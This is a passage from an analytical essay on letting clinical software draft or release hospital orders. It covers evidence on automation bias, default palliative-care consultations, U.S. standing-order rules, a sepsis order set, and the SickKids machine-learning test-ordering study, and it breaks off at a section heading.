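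The effect was much larger in an experiment on mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

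That study did not use a real AI product, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time. Readers could do better or worse with a more accurate product, because they would be misled less often but would also have less reason to keep checking for errors.

Some evidence also comes from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The clinicians caught the other three-quarters of the errors, a far larger share than the mammogram readers caught.

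Most of this research concerns diagnosis, which is a somewhat different task from approving an order. A doctor can see fairly easily that the laboratory already has a sample, or that a drug is on the patient's allergy list, but will find it much harder to tell that a patient with a fast pulse and a fever has no infection. The experiments are therefore more relevant to drafted orders for antibiotics than to drafted orders for a lactate test.

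### Willingness to overrule

A high override rate for alerts is poor evidence that doctors would stop a bad order. Doctors with alert fatigue often dismiss alerts because it takes only one click, but one click on a drafted order signs it. Under approval by silence, the order goes out if the doctor does nothing. A tired doctor may therefore ignore good alerts and also let bad orders through.

An override rate is also no better than an acceptance rate as a measure of how carefully doctors check. Doctors do not always dismiss bad alerts, either. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

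The best evidence on approval by silence comes from palliative care, which treats symptoms and helps seriously ill patients decide what care they want. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 11 American hospitals with 34,239 patients aged 65 or over who had advanced chronic lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Each hospital began with usual care, in which doctors chose whether to order a consultation, and switched to default orders at a randomly assigned time.

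After the switch, the electronic record identified eligible patients and consultations were ordered for them by default, according to the trial's registry entry, *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services*. Doctors received an alert about the order. They had up to 24 hours to opt out, according to the University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center, whose team ran the trial, and patients or their families could also decline.

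The main analysis covered the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. Of those with default orders, 43.9% had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and they had it sooner, an average of 3.4 days after admission instead of 4.6. The trial was designed to change length of stay, but the median was only 0.53% shorter with default orders (95% confidence interval, 3.51% shorter to 2.53% longer). Patients with default orders had 40% higher odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 30% higher odds of going to a hospice. Deaths in hospital were similar, at 4.7% and 4.2%.

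HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* reported a more favorable figure, that stays were almost 10% shorter among patients who got a consultation because of the default. That figure has to be a statistical estimate, because some patients would have had a consultation anyway and nobody can observe which ones. It is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone in the two groups.

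The National Institute on Aging's *Can palliative care consults in hospitals improve end of life care* (2024) reports that clinicians cancelled 9.6% of the default orders. Their reasons included that the patient had no current need and that the main team was already dealing with it. In Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care*, Courtright took the low rate as a sign that clinicians generally found the approach acceptable.

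Under usual care, five patients in six had no consultation. When the order was already in place, doctors cancelled it for only one patient in ten. For most patients, then, whether the order went ahead depended on what would happen if the doctor did nothing. The low cancellation rate may reflect approval, but it fits other explanations equally well. Some doctors may have wanted the consultation all along and never got round to ordering it, some may have had no strong view, and some may not have read the alert.

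The default can still be useful if doctors order too few consultations because they forget. Usual care also has a default, which is that no consultation happens unless a doctor orders one. But ordering by default works best for actions like this one. A needless consultation wastes a specialist's time, but the family can refuse it and nobody is harmed if the doctor misses the alert. An unneeded dose of antibiotics can harm the patient if the doctor misses the alert, and the family doesn't have the same chance to refuse it.

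In the trial, doctors left about 90% of the orders in place, but fewer than half of the patients had a consultation. HealthDay mentions staffing as a possible reason, and the hospitals did not have to hire more palliative-care staff for the trial.

Parikh and colleagues found similar results in 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Every Sunday an algorithm scored patients with advanced lung cancer or certain digestive cancers. In the clinics with default referrals, clinicians received an inbox message explaining the reason for the referral and had 48 hours to opt out. If they didn't, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit. Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients (10.5%), most commonly because the patient wasn't ill enough to need a visit.

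Of the remaining 265 patients, 166 agreed to a visit and 99 did not, so three times as many referrals stopped at the patient as at the doctor. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients completed a visit, against 8.3% in the clinics with usual care. Among those who died, 6 of 92 had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, against 14 of 87 with usual care, though quality of life did not differ. Silence from the doctor was safer here because the patient still had to agree. The woman on the surgical ward could also refuse a needle at four in the morning, but she would be half asleep and would probably assume that a doctor had ordered it.

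### Designs that make review better

Supporters of case-by-case approval can reply that most of these studies tested badly designed review. A hospital could show the reviewer better evidence, point out the doubtful cases, ask for reasons, or send the reviewer fewer orders.

The results on showing evidence are mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as either a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

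Some of that advantage probably came from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a bare answer (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the advantage of seeing the reasoning was no longer significant, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured seeing it.

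The most important measure for approval is how often the radiologists accepted a wrong answer. They did so in about 30% of cases when shown the reasoning and in 25% to 31% when shown only the diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. They did far worse with the ranked list, giving the model's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. The list seems to have discouraged doubt, although seeing alternatives ought to encourage it.

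*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an image that showed what the model had relied on raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. A doctor reviewing an order would probably find it more useful to see facts they can check, such as the four readings that raised the woman's score and the time of her last blood test, than to see how the model weighed them, though none of these studies tested that.

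Warning the reviewer about a particular case looks more promising. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light calculated from three language models' ratings. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

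The interval is wide, and the doctors knew they were in a study. If all three models miss the same error, the traffic light will show green for a bad order, giving the doctor one more reason to sign it. The trial measured the average effect across six cases, half of them with errors, but a hospital would also need to know what happens when the light is green and the order is wrong.

Asking for a reason can help or hurt, depending on who has to give it. In the Tennessee clinics, only clinicians who opted out had to give one. That makes sense if the aim is more referrals, but not if the aim is to catch bad orders, because it makes refusing an order more work than accepting it. A hospital worried about needless antibiotics could ask for a reason when the doctor accepts the drafted order, or ask for one either way. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023), the registry entry for a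 trial in six University of Pennsylvania hospitals, describes an alternative to a default that applies when clinicians do nothing. The health record prompts clinicians to choose between providing palliative care themselves and calling in specialists.

The last option is to reserve review for uncertain cases. If only a quarter of the night doctor's 120 orders needed approval, the load would fall from two hours to 30 minutes, and the doctor might actually read them. The other 90 would go out under standing approval, which makes them A3. Jia and colleagues' proposal to delegate cases that meet defined criteria is similar. This option depends on the software accurately estimating when it is likely to be wrong, and a biased model can assign high confidence to wrong answers. A hospital could guard against this by also sending the doctor a random sample of the high-confidence orders. Reviewing one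 in ten of the 90 would add nine minutes a night.

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, compares clinicians who supervise automated decisions to pilots after autopilot was introduced in the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost some of their manual skill, until research, redesign and training reduced these problems. AHRQ wants hospitals to train clinicians in when to rely on a tool and when to question it. That is sensible, but the flawed advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training.

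A hospital can test its own reviewers with the method used in these trials. It could take past cases, plant errors in some of the drafted orders, and count how many errors the doctors catch at their normal working speed. No patient would be at risk, and the hospital would learn much more than it can from counting signed approvals.

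## Pre-approved order sets

Hospitals approved clinical actions in advance long before they had prediction software, usually through standing orders. A standing order that covers a group of tests and treatments for one condition works as a pre-approved order set. Software that released those orders would rely on the same approval.

### The federal conditions

An American hospital has to meet federal conditions to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it may use standing orders, order sets and protocols only if it meets four requirements:

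- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved them.
- The hospital can show that they are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups review them regularly to decide whether they are still useful and safe.
- The practitioner who gave the order, or another who is responsible for the patient, promptly dates, times and authenticates it in the patient's record.

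Drugs given under a standing order must meet the same requirements. An authorised practitioner also has to sign for them, though the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) exempts influenza and pneumococcal vaccines.

The four requirements come from a final rule, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012). CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, found that hospitals had no standard definition of a standing order, so it regulated how they use such orders without defining the term. In practice, whether an order set is a standing order depends on who can start it. A set that a nurse may start before any doctor has ordered it is a standing order, whatever the hospital calls it, but a menu from which a doctor builds orders for one patient is not. By the same logic, a set that software may release would need approval as a standing order.

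CMS wrote in the rule that "there must be an initiating order" from an authorised practitioner before staff use a standing order for a particular patient. This is hard to apply because, read strictly, it would make the nurse ask a doctor first, which defeats the purpose of a standing order. But the same passage expects hospital policies to describe how authorised staff initiate standing orders in well-defined clinical situations, and in practice a nurse starts the order and a practitioner signs afterwards. A similar dispute arose in 2008, when federal guidance threw emergency medicine into what the news report *CMS memo OKs use of standing orders* describes as "a state of turmoil". CMS then removed a note that it thought was causing confusion, and stated that the timing of the paperwork should not hold up an emergency response.

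The 2012 rule also forbids hospitals to use standing orders in a way that requires staff who can't write orders to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice, so the criteria have to be specific. It is unclear how this restriction applies to a program, because a program has no scope of practice and CMS wrote about "authorized staff" without discussing software that starts orders by itself. A program that applies a written rule arguably makes no clinical decision, so it might comply more easily than a nurse.

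The 2012 rule doesn't set a time limit for "promptly." It dropped an earlier requirement to authenticate orders within 48 hours, which most commenters considered burdensome and of no benefit to safety. One commenter asked who would catch errors without the deadline. The deadline makes little difference for a blood test, because the nurse has already drawn the blood by the time a doctor signs the next morning.

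The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) says they are not, but warns that Medicare and other insurers may refuse to pay for a service if no physician has evaluated the patient, or if the record does not show why that patient needed it. A hospital whose software orders hundreds of tests may therefore have to pay for some of them itself.

### What the nurse adds

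The emergency directive at Lakeridge Health in Ontario covers almost 30 complaints and procedures. Each has a table listing the permitted orders, indications, contraindications and any notes.

Software could apply some of these tables almost as written. A nurse may give 650 mg of acetaminophen to an adult whose temperature is at least 38°C, unless the patient has had a dose in the past four hours, has had more than three doses in the past day, or has a history of liver disease. All of this information could be in the patient's record. Other tables require someone in the room. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is for patients with a known or suspected overdose who breathe fewer than ten times a minute, have low oxygen or show signs of respiratory distress. The only criterion for continuous heart monitoring is the nurse's professional judgement.

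So the directive does let nurses give drugs without asking a doctor, including a drug as powerful as naloxone, though not antibiotics for sepsis.

The sepsis table is also open-ended. It requires symptoms "including but not limited to" two or more of the listed signs, so a nurse with a strong suspicion can act on something that is not on the list, but a program can't match an open-ended list.

Nurses also review the patient's diagnosis and history, choose which of the permitted orders to use, and ask for the patient's consent. If the patient refuses, the directive does not apply. In an emergency, a nurse can go ahead without consent, but only if the patient is incapable of giving it and is suffering severely or at risk of serious harm, and there is no time to ask someone who can decide for them. Every two years, each nurse retakes an online course and the department's council reviews the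 directive.

### Software in the nurse's place

Suppose the surgical ward adopts a similar sepsis directive and lets a program start it. For the woman who had the bowel operation, the program would go through these steps at two in the morning:

1. *Match the criteria.* The nurse enters the readings, which give three of the listed signs. The program can't supply the clinical suspicion, so the hospital has to drop that criterion, ask the nurse to confirm it, or put a model's score in its place.
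2. *Check the exclusions.* The program searches the record for a recent lactate result, an order that is already waiting, or a decision to stop further tests. A blank field does not mean the answer is no, because somebody may have forgotten to fill it in.
3. *Release the orders.* It sends the permitted items to the laboratory under the name of the standing order.
4. *Notify staff.* The nurse has to draw the blood and ask the woman whether she agrees. The doctor has to know that a result is on its way.
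5. *Record the reason.* The entry lists the readings, their times, the version of the criteria and any check that the program could not complete. Lakeridge requires the name of whoever used the directive, and here that should be the program. Entering the nurse's name would make the record false.
6. *Obtain the signature.* The responsible doctor signs, cancels whatever has not happened yet, or declines to authenticate an order that the woman did not need. The hospital can learn a lot about its trigger from these refusals if somebody counts them.

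The second step is easy to get wrong. For *Barriers to and Facilitators for Acceptance of Comprehensive Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Jones, Banks and colleagues interviewed 22 trauma clinicians about a prototype that would guide the care of patients with broken ribs. Seven complained that existing tools produce overlapping orders that confuse nurses and create cleanup work for doctors. One surgeon called this "bogus work". More clinicians may have had the same complaint, because the interviewers did not ask about duplicates directly.

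Seventeen of the 22 clinicians interviewed wanted the tool to open automatically with suitable orders already ticked. Eight of the 11 physicians also wanted room for their own judgement. They were asking for less typing, and a clinician would still have to sign the ticked orders, so the interviews don't show that they would accept software that sends the orders itself. The clinicians also pointed out that a set written for one hospital may not work in another. The prototype included an anaesthesia consultation that some hospitals could not provide, and a nurse in one emergency department said hers had no respiratory therapist.

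Putting a protocol into software can also distort it. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* examined how intensive care staff follow a protocol for taking patients off ventilators. The electronic record contained a rigid version that did not match how staff thought about the work, and they had to make an extra effort to get credit for steps they had taken. The study recommends that software identify eligible patients and guide staff through the steps, which would leave the decision to act with the staff.

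### The sepsis set, item by item

A hospital does not have to treat the whole set alike. For the woman on the ward, a cautious division might look like this:

| Item | At two in the morning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readings every hour | Release | They take a nurse a few minutes |
| Lactate | Release | It needs only a small blood sample |
| Two sets of blood cultures | Release, unless the nurse objects | They should come before antibiotics, but skin bacteria can give a misleading result |
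| Half a litre of fluid | Hold | Her blood pressure is normal |
| Antibiotics | Hold, with a draft ready to sign | Nobody has established an infection, and staff can't take back a dose |

The main reason to let the software release the tests is to save time. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign sets a three-hour limit for giving antibiotics in possible sepsis, so if the count starts at two o'clock, the limit is five. If the only doctor is in the operating theatre until four and the tests wait for the doctor, one hour remains to draw the blood, run the lactate and decide. If the software releases the tests at two, the lactate result is ready when the doctor comes out. The cultures will take a day or more to grow, but the laboratory already has the sample, so the antibiotics don't have to wait for blood to be drawn.

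In the earlier example, 80 patients without sepsis would have blood taken for cultures in the night, and a few would probably get antibiotics anyway because skin bacteria caused a false positive. Pre-approving cultures is therefore harder to justify than pre-approving lactate tests, and a hospital could reasonably delay cultures until a nurse confirms the suspicion of sepsis.

Lakeridge's directive lets nurses give fluid for low blood pressure without asking a physician first, though they must notify one immediately. A program can read the blood pressure, but it can't listen to the patient's lungs or look for swollen legs to check for signs of heart failure. It could alert the nurse, who would examine the patient and start the fluid under the directive.

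### A rule and a score

Anyone on the approving committee can read a written criterion and work out which patients it covers. NEWS2, for example, has six scores of 0 to 3 and a yes-or-no item for oxygen, so there are at most

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 8,192

combinations of points. A computer can list every one that reaches 5, and a doctor who dislikes some of them can object before the hospital approves the rule.

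When an order depends on a trained model, the committee can't tell which patients will have the test from a rule such as "order a lactate if the model's probability is at least 12%". Even if each of the model's 60 pieces of information could only be high or low, there would be 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion, which is too many to check individually. Two patients with identical pulse, breathing and temperature may fall on different sides of the 12% threshold because of a kidney test from last week.

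Approving such a protocol arguably still counts as approving the action, because standing approval has always covered patients whom the doctors have never met. Nobody has listed the cases that a nurse will find suspicious either. The committee may even know more about the model than about the nurses. It can run a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients without showing staff the output or ordering anything. After three months, it can review the records of the patients the model would have tested and count how many needed the test. Few hospitals could produce a similar count for their nurses' suspicions.

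The other answer is that the committee has approved the model as a source of decisions without approving the decisions themselves. The committee knows only the model's average performance on past patients, which can hide a group for whom it does badly. The group of patients covered can also change without anyone editing the protocol. If the laboratory changes how it reports a test, or the vendor updates the model, "at least 12%" may pick out different patients the next day, while "temperature above 38°C" still means the same thing. Unlike the model, a nurse who acts on a suspicion has seen the patient, can explain the suspicion and holds a licence.

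The federal evidence requirement adds to the difficulty. National guidelines support measuring lactate when sepsis is possible, but they don't establish that a score of 12% on one hospital's model means sepsis is possible. The hospital would have to supply that evidence itself.

The first answer is good enough for a lactate test but not for antibiotics. With a lactate test, the committee can accept a known share of mistakes because each one has minor consequences. But a doctor who approves an antibiotic dose in advance should be able to say which patients will get it, and nobody can do that when a score triggers the order.

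A hospital can avoid much of the problem by using the model only to narrow a written rule. The program would release a lactate test if the patient has two of the listed signs *and* the model's probability is at least 12%. Suppose the written rule alone picks out 300 patients in 1,000, including 45 of the 50 with sepsis, and the model keeps 110 of them, including 38 with sepsis. The positive predictive value rises from 15% to about 35%, and every patient tested meets criteria that the committee could read and approve. However, the combined rule misses seven patients with sepsis whom the written rule alone would have caught. It also can't find patients before they have the signs, which is the model's main attraction.

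### Protocols that give exact instructions

Alan Morris, a physician at the University of Utah, and a large group of collaborators have long argued for protocols detailed enough to leave the clinician almost nothing to interpret. Morris, Stagg and colleagues call these protocols eActions in *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols*. Different clinicians who enter the same patient data get the same instruction and take the same action. An ordinary guideline might advise reducing a ventilator's oxygen as the patient improves, whereas an eAction would give the new setting.

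The argument starts from the limits of human attention. In an abstract for the *2023 MCBK global meeting*, Morris writes that clinicians approve almost every intervention and most decision tools are too vague to help them. Clinicians fill the gaps with their own habits, so similar patients get different care for no good reason. But consistency helps only if the protocol is right, because if it is wrong, every patient gets the same wrong treatment. In *Computer clinical decision support that automates personalized clinical care* (2022), Morris, Horvat and colleagues accept that evidence-based guidelines cover only a small fraction of the care clinicians deliver.

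The trials mostly concern ventilators. East, Heermann and colleagues (1999), in *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation*, randomised 200 adults with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, at ten American centres. Survival did not differ significantly, but the trial could detect only a large effect. With 100 patients in each group and about 40% dying, chance alone could produce a gap of 13 percentage points. PEDro, a database that rates trials, gives this one 4 out of 10 for quality and does not credit it with concealed allocation or comparable groups at the start.

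A recent trial in children had a better result. Medical Dialogues' *Pediatric ARDS Study Shows Early Weaning Benefit With Lung-Diaphragm Protective Ventilation* describes a single-centre trial that enrolled 248 children with the same syndrome between 2017 and 2024. Staff treated one group using a program called REDvent and a pressure probe in the gullet that measures how hard the child is working to breathe. These children came off the ventilator sooner than those under usual care, though the probe may account for some of the benefit.

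REDvent "recommends changes" to the ventilator's settings, Robinder Khemani, who led the trial, told Respiratory Therapy. It does not make the changes itself. In an earlier pilot with 32 children, staff accepted over 75% of the recommendations, according to Physician's Weekly. They turned down the rest, and a program that acted by itself would have made those changes as well. Nobody can tell whether the children would have done better or worse without knowing how many of the refusals were right. The trial supports detailed advice that a clinician checks, which is A1 on Liu and Liu's scale.

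### When the software releases the order

There seem to be few published hospital studies in which software itself released the items in an order set. The closest large trial, of default palliative care consultations, involved a single order that could wait a day. A sepsis order set has several items, some of which can't wait.

*Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* argues for automating another single order, the request for a surgical evaluation. When a scan showed appendicitis, 99.8% of patients had this evaluation, but the median delay before anyone requested it was half an hour. The paper argues that the request has "essentially no decision content" and that a written protocol would not remove the delay, because someone would still have to notice the scan result and make the request. A program could read the radiologist's report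 and request the surgeon immediately.

This is still a proposal, since the researchers reviewed past cases and did not build or test the software. The 99.8% also applies to scans that really were positive, and a program would have to identify those from free-text reports. If it misread one report in 50 as positive, its mistakes would far outnumber the two patients in 1,000 who did not need a surgeon. Even so, the percentage is useful for choosing which orders to release, and a hospital can look up how often its doctors ordered the item themselves after seeing the trigger. Doctors nearly always order a surgical consultation after a positive scan, but they would have good reason to withhold antibiotics from most of the patients flagged by a sepsis trigger that is right a third of the time.

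## Laboratory and imaging requests started by a model

Laboratories have long used reflex testing, in which the result of one test automatically triggers another. If a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone is outside the normal range, many laboratories measure a second thyroid hormone in the same blood sample without asking the doctor who ordered the first test. Another common example is a urine culture done automatically when the first urine test shows signs of infection.

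Laboratories also release many results automatically, using set rules. When an analyser measures potassium, for example, software checks that the analyser reported no fault, that the value is within set limits, and that it does not differ too much from the patient's last one. If the value passes, the software files it directly in the record. Otherwise, it holds the value for a technologist to review.

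Both practices are A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, because nobody authorises the second thyroid test or the release of the potassium value for that patient. They still cause little controversy, because a doctor has already decided to investigate the thyroid and the blood is already in the laboratory, so the patient does not need to give more. The rule is also short enough for the laboratory's doctors to read, and they can run it on last year's results before they switch it on.

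Reflex testing carries forward any mistake made in ordering the first test. *Give the Test a Rest* (2019), a toolkit from Choosing Wisely Canada, a campaign against unnecessary care, collects several professional bodies' warnings against testing the urine of patients without symptoms, because a false positive can lead to treatment they don't need. An automatic culture brings such a patient a step closer to antibiotics.

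Ordering the first test is harder for a model because no doctor has yet decided to investigate, and someone still has to collect the sample or take the X-ray.

### The SickKids study

Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, examined whether a model could order tests for children in the emergency department of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model would order them as soon as a nurse finished triage, the short first assessment that determines how urgently a patient needs a doctor. In adult departments, nurses often order tests at this point under medical directives. Nurses in children's departments do this less often, partly because of concerns about overtesting. Small children, unlike most adults, may need a lot of coaxing or a catheter to provide a urine sample.

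The researchers used the records of all 77,219 visits between July 2018 and June 2019 and chose six tests. The models received the information available at triage, such as the child's age, weight, pulse, temperature, symptoms and urgency score. They also received the nurse's free-text note, which a program had converted into coded medical terms. Each visit had 6,513 pieces of information in total.

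The models predicted a diagnosis, which the system then mapped to a test. For example, one model estimated whether a child had a broken wrist or forearm, and a high enough score would trigger a forearm X-ray. Singh and colleagues chose this approach so that the models would not learn differences in how readily doctors order tests. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, instead trained models to predict the use of laboratory tests directly. A model that does this well will also reproduce the tests that doctors order out of habit.

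Singh and colleagues trained their models on the first 55% of visits, used the next 15% for validation and measured performance on the last 30%. This split is closer to real use than a random one, because a live model always works on patients who arrive after its training data ends. Of the three types of model they compared, a neural network had the highest positive predictive value for all six tests.

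They then set the thresholds high to limit needless orders, accepting that the models would miss many children who needed a test. These children would wait for a doctor, as every child does now. The table gives the neural network's results. The numbers of early and needless tests come from applying the published accuracy figures to the whole year.

| Test | Children who had the test or the diagnosis | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Correct early tests | Needless tests | Mean minutes from triage to order |
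|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine dipstick | 9,631 | 30% | 91% | 2,889 | 286 | 183 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 2,709 | 10% | 86% | 271 | 44 | 163 |
| Electrocardiogram | 2,032 | 60% | 84% | 1,219 | 232 | 136 |
| Bilirubin (jaundice) | 1,344 | 90% | 94% | 1,210 | 77 | 131 |
| Forearm X-ray | 1,038 | 10% | 77% | 104 | 31 | 123 |
| Testicular ultrasound | 460 | 40% | 88% | 184 | 25 | 78 |

The urine test would account for about half of the correct early tests. The arithmetic for it is:

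9,631 × 0.30 = 2,889 correct early tests

2,889 ÷ 0.91 = 3,175 orders in total

3,175 − 2,889 = 286 needless tests

Adding 286 tests to the 9,631 children gives a ratio of 1.03, which matches the 3% of excess testing that Singh and colleagues report.

The forearm model shows how a popular measure of accuracy, the area under the curve, can mislead. This measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen child who needs the test higher than one who doesn't. The forearm model scored 0.98 out of 1, but even with a threshold so high that it found only one in ten of the children who needed the X-ray, almost a quarter of its orders would have been needless. Few children in an emergency department need a forearm X-ray, which lowers the positive predictive value, just as the rarity of sepsis did in the earlier example.

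Singh and colleagues write that their system could streamline care for 22.3% of visits, but that figure is too high for the thresholds they chose. The six groups in the table total 17,214 children, or 22.3% of the 77,219 visits, so the figure includes everyone who had one of the tests or diagnoses, even those the models would miss. The correct early tests total 5,877, or at most 7.6% of visits, since some children may have had two.

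### How much time an early test saves

On average, 165 minutes passed between the end of triage and the order for the test. A model that ordered the test at triage would bring the order forward by about that much, but the child would not necessarily go home 165 minutes sooner.

Suppose a child sees a doctor 183 minutes after triage and a urine result takes 45 minutes. Under usual care, the doctor orders the test at 183 minutes and has the result at 228. If the model orders the test at triage, the result is ready at 45 minutes and the doctor has it at 183, which saves the child 45 minutes. In general, the time saved is the shorter of the wait for the doctor and the wait for the result.

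The time saved could be greater if the department acted on early results, for instance by moving a child with a worrying ultrasound to the front of the queue. Children who leave sooner also free rooms for others. Singh and colleagues call the 165 minutes a potential gain and say a proper study of patient flow should come next. SickKids' *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI*, a publicity piece, is less careful and anticipates that patients will spend two to three hours less in the department on average.

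### Whether any order has gone live

After the study, SickKids moved its test-ordering models into a silent trial, with their output hidden from staff. In March 2025, Canadian Healthcare Technology's *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* reported that most of the emergency department's triage models were still at this stage and awaiting final approval. Robert Greer, technical director of the hospital's AI programme, expected them to be in clinical use by early 2026.

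That does not seem to have happened for test orders. In A Dose of Optimism's *Optimistic Canadians*, a podcast episode apparently from spring 2026, Singh called the test-ordering work a research project and said the models had been in a silent trial for almost two years. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *6 UK hospitals partner with SickKids AI program* (April 2026), a report on a visit by British hospital leaders, describes AI tools that help clinicians identify patients' needs earlier but does not mention automatic orders. There seems to be no public account of a child at SickKids having a test because a model ordered it.

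The request that has gone live is for a psychiatric consultation. When a child arrives in a mental health crisis and meets set criteria, software calls the psychiatry team before an emergency doctor has seen the child. Singh calls this automating the consultation, while the University of Toronto's *‘We’re improving patient safety’* describes it as an automatic notification. Singh told the podcast that it had cut the time from arrival to psychiatric consultation by 55%. He is also the founder and chief executive of Hero AI, which makes the software, so an independent evaluation would carry more weight.

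Singh also said on the podcast that the test-ordering models "work incredibly well" in the silent trial. That may be true of their accuracy, but a silent trial can't show whether early tests shorten visits, because no patient is tested early. It also can't show what parents do when a nurse asks for a urine sample that no doctor has requested. Answering those questions requires both steps planned in the 2022 paper: studies of how staff and families would use the system, followed by a clinical trial.

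### When to order without asking

If a model can predict a child's needs with few false positives, Singh asked on the podcast, "should we not just order the test?" That depends on what the hospital gains from a correct order and loses from an unnecessary one.

Let *p* be the probability that a child needs the test. Let *B* be the benefit of having it early for a child who needs it, and *C* the harm of having it for a child who doesn't. The comparison is with waiting for the doctor, which counts as zero. Ordering now brings *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average if

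*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

This is the acting threshold. *B* is the benefit of having the test early, because a child for whom the model doesn't request the test can still have it when the doctor arrives. So *B* is smaller than the full benefit of the test, which raises the threshold.

*B* and *C* must be in the same unit. In the earlier example, an early urine result saved 45 minutes, so *B* is 45. If a needless test takes only 15 minutes of coaxing, *C* is 15 and the threshold is 15 / (45 + 15), or 25%. But if the child needs a catheter, and the hospital considers a needless one as bad as 135 minutes of waiting, the threshold is 135 / (45 + 135), or 75%. An automatic order can therefore be justified for a ten-year-old who only needs coaxing but not for a baby who needs a catheter, even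 if both are equally likely to need the test.

The harm also differs between tests. Singh and colleagues point out that X-rays expose children to radiation, and that an abdominal ultrasound uses no radiation but takes up costly equipment and staff. A false positive also adds to *C* if it leads to more tests or an unnecessary drug.

Even a very inaccurate trigger can justify some actions. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of electronic records, had a positive predictive value of 3% across eight emergency departments in New York. On average, ordering something for every child it flags is worthwhile only if the benefit to a child with sepsis is more than 32 times the harm to a child without it. A repeat set of readings might well meet that condition, but a blood culture is much less likely to.

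### The last patient to qualify

A positive predictive value is an average over everyone for whom the trigger fires. The acting threshold applies to each patient, and patients who only just qualify are less likely to need the test than the average suggests. Suppose the 3,175 urine orders break down like this (the groups are invented, but the totals match the study):

| Model's score | Orders | Children who need the test | Share |
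|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |
| High | 800 | 694 | 87% |
| Just above the cut-off | 375 | 255 | 68% |
| All | 3,175 | 2,889 | 91% |

If the acting threshold is 75%, the hospital shouldn't order automatically for the last group, even though the average of 91% is well above the threshold. Those 375 orders do more harm than good, which the average doesn't show because of the good results in the first group. If the acting threshold is 25%, the cut-off is too strict, because even the last group is far above 25%. Many children below the cut-off are then waiting for a test they could have had early.

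The SickKids thresholds could be too high or too low. Singh and colleagues chose them to keep false positives low and acknowledge that the ideal threshold depends on each test's risks and costs, but they do not assign values to *B* and *C*. An abdominal ultrasound model that finds one child in ten may be suitably cautious, or it may keep children with appendicitis waiting unnecessarily.

A hospital also can't use a model's raw score as *p* in the formula. The researchers trained the models with class weighting, which gives more weight to errors on the few children with a diagnosis. This tends to push scores above the true probabilities. The scores also refer to the diagnosis, while *p* refers to the need for a test. Staff would first have to group past patients by score and calculate what share of each group needed the test.

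### What the study counted as correct

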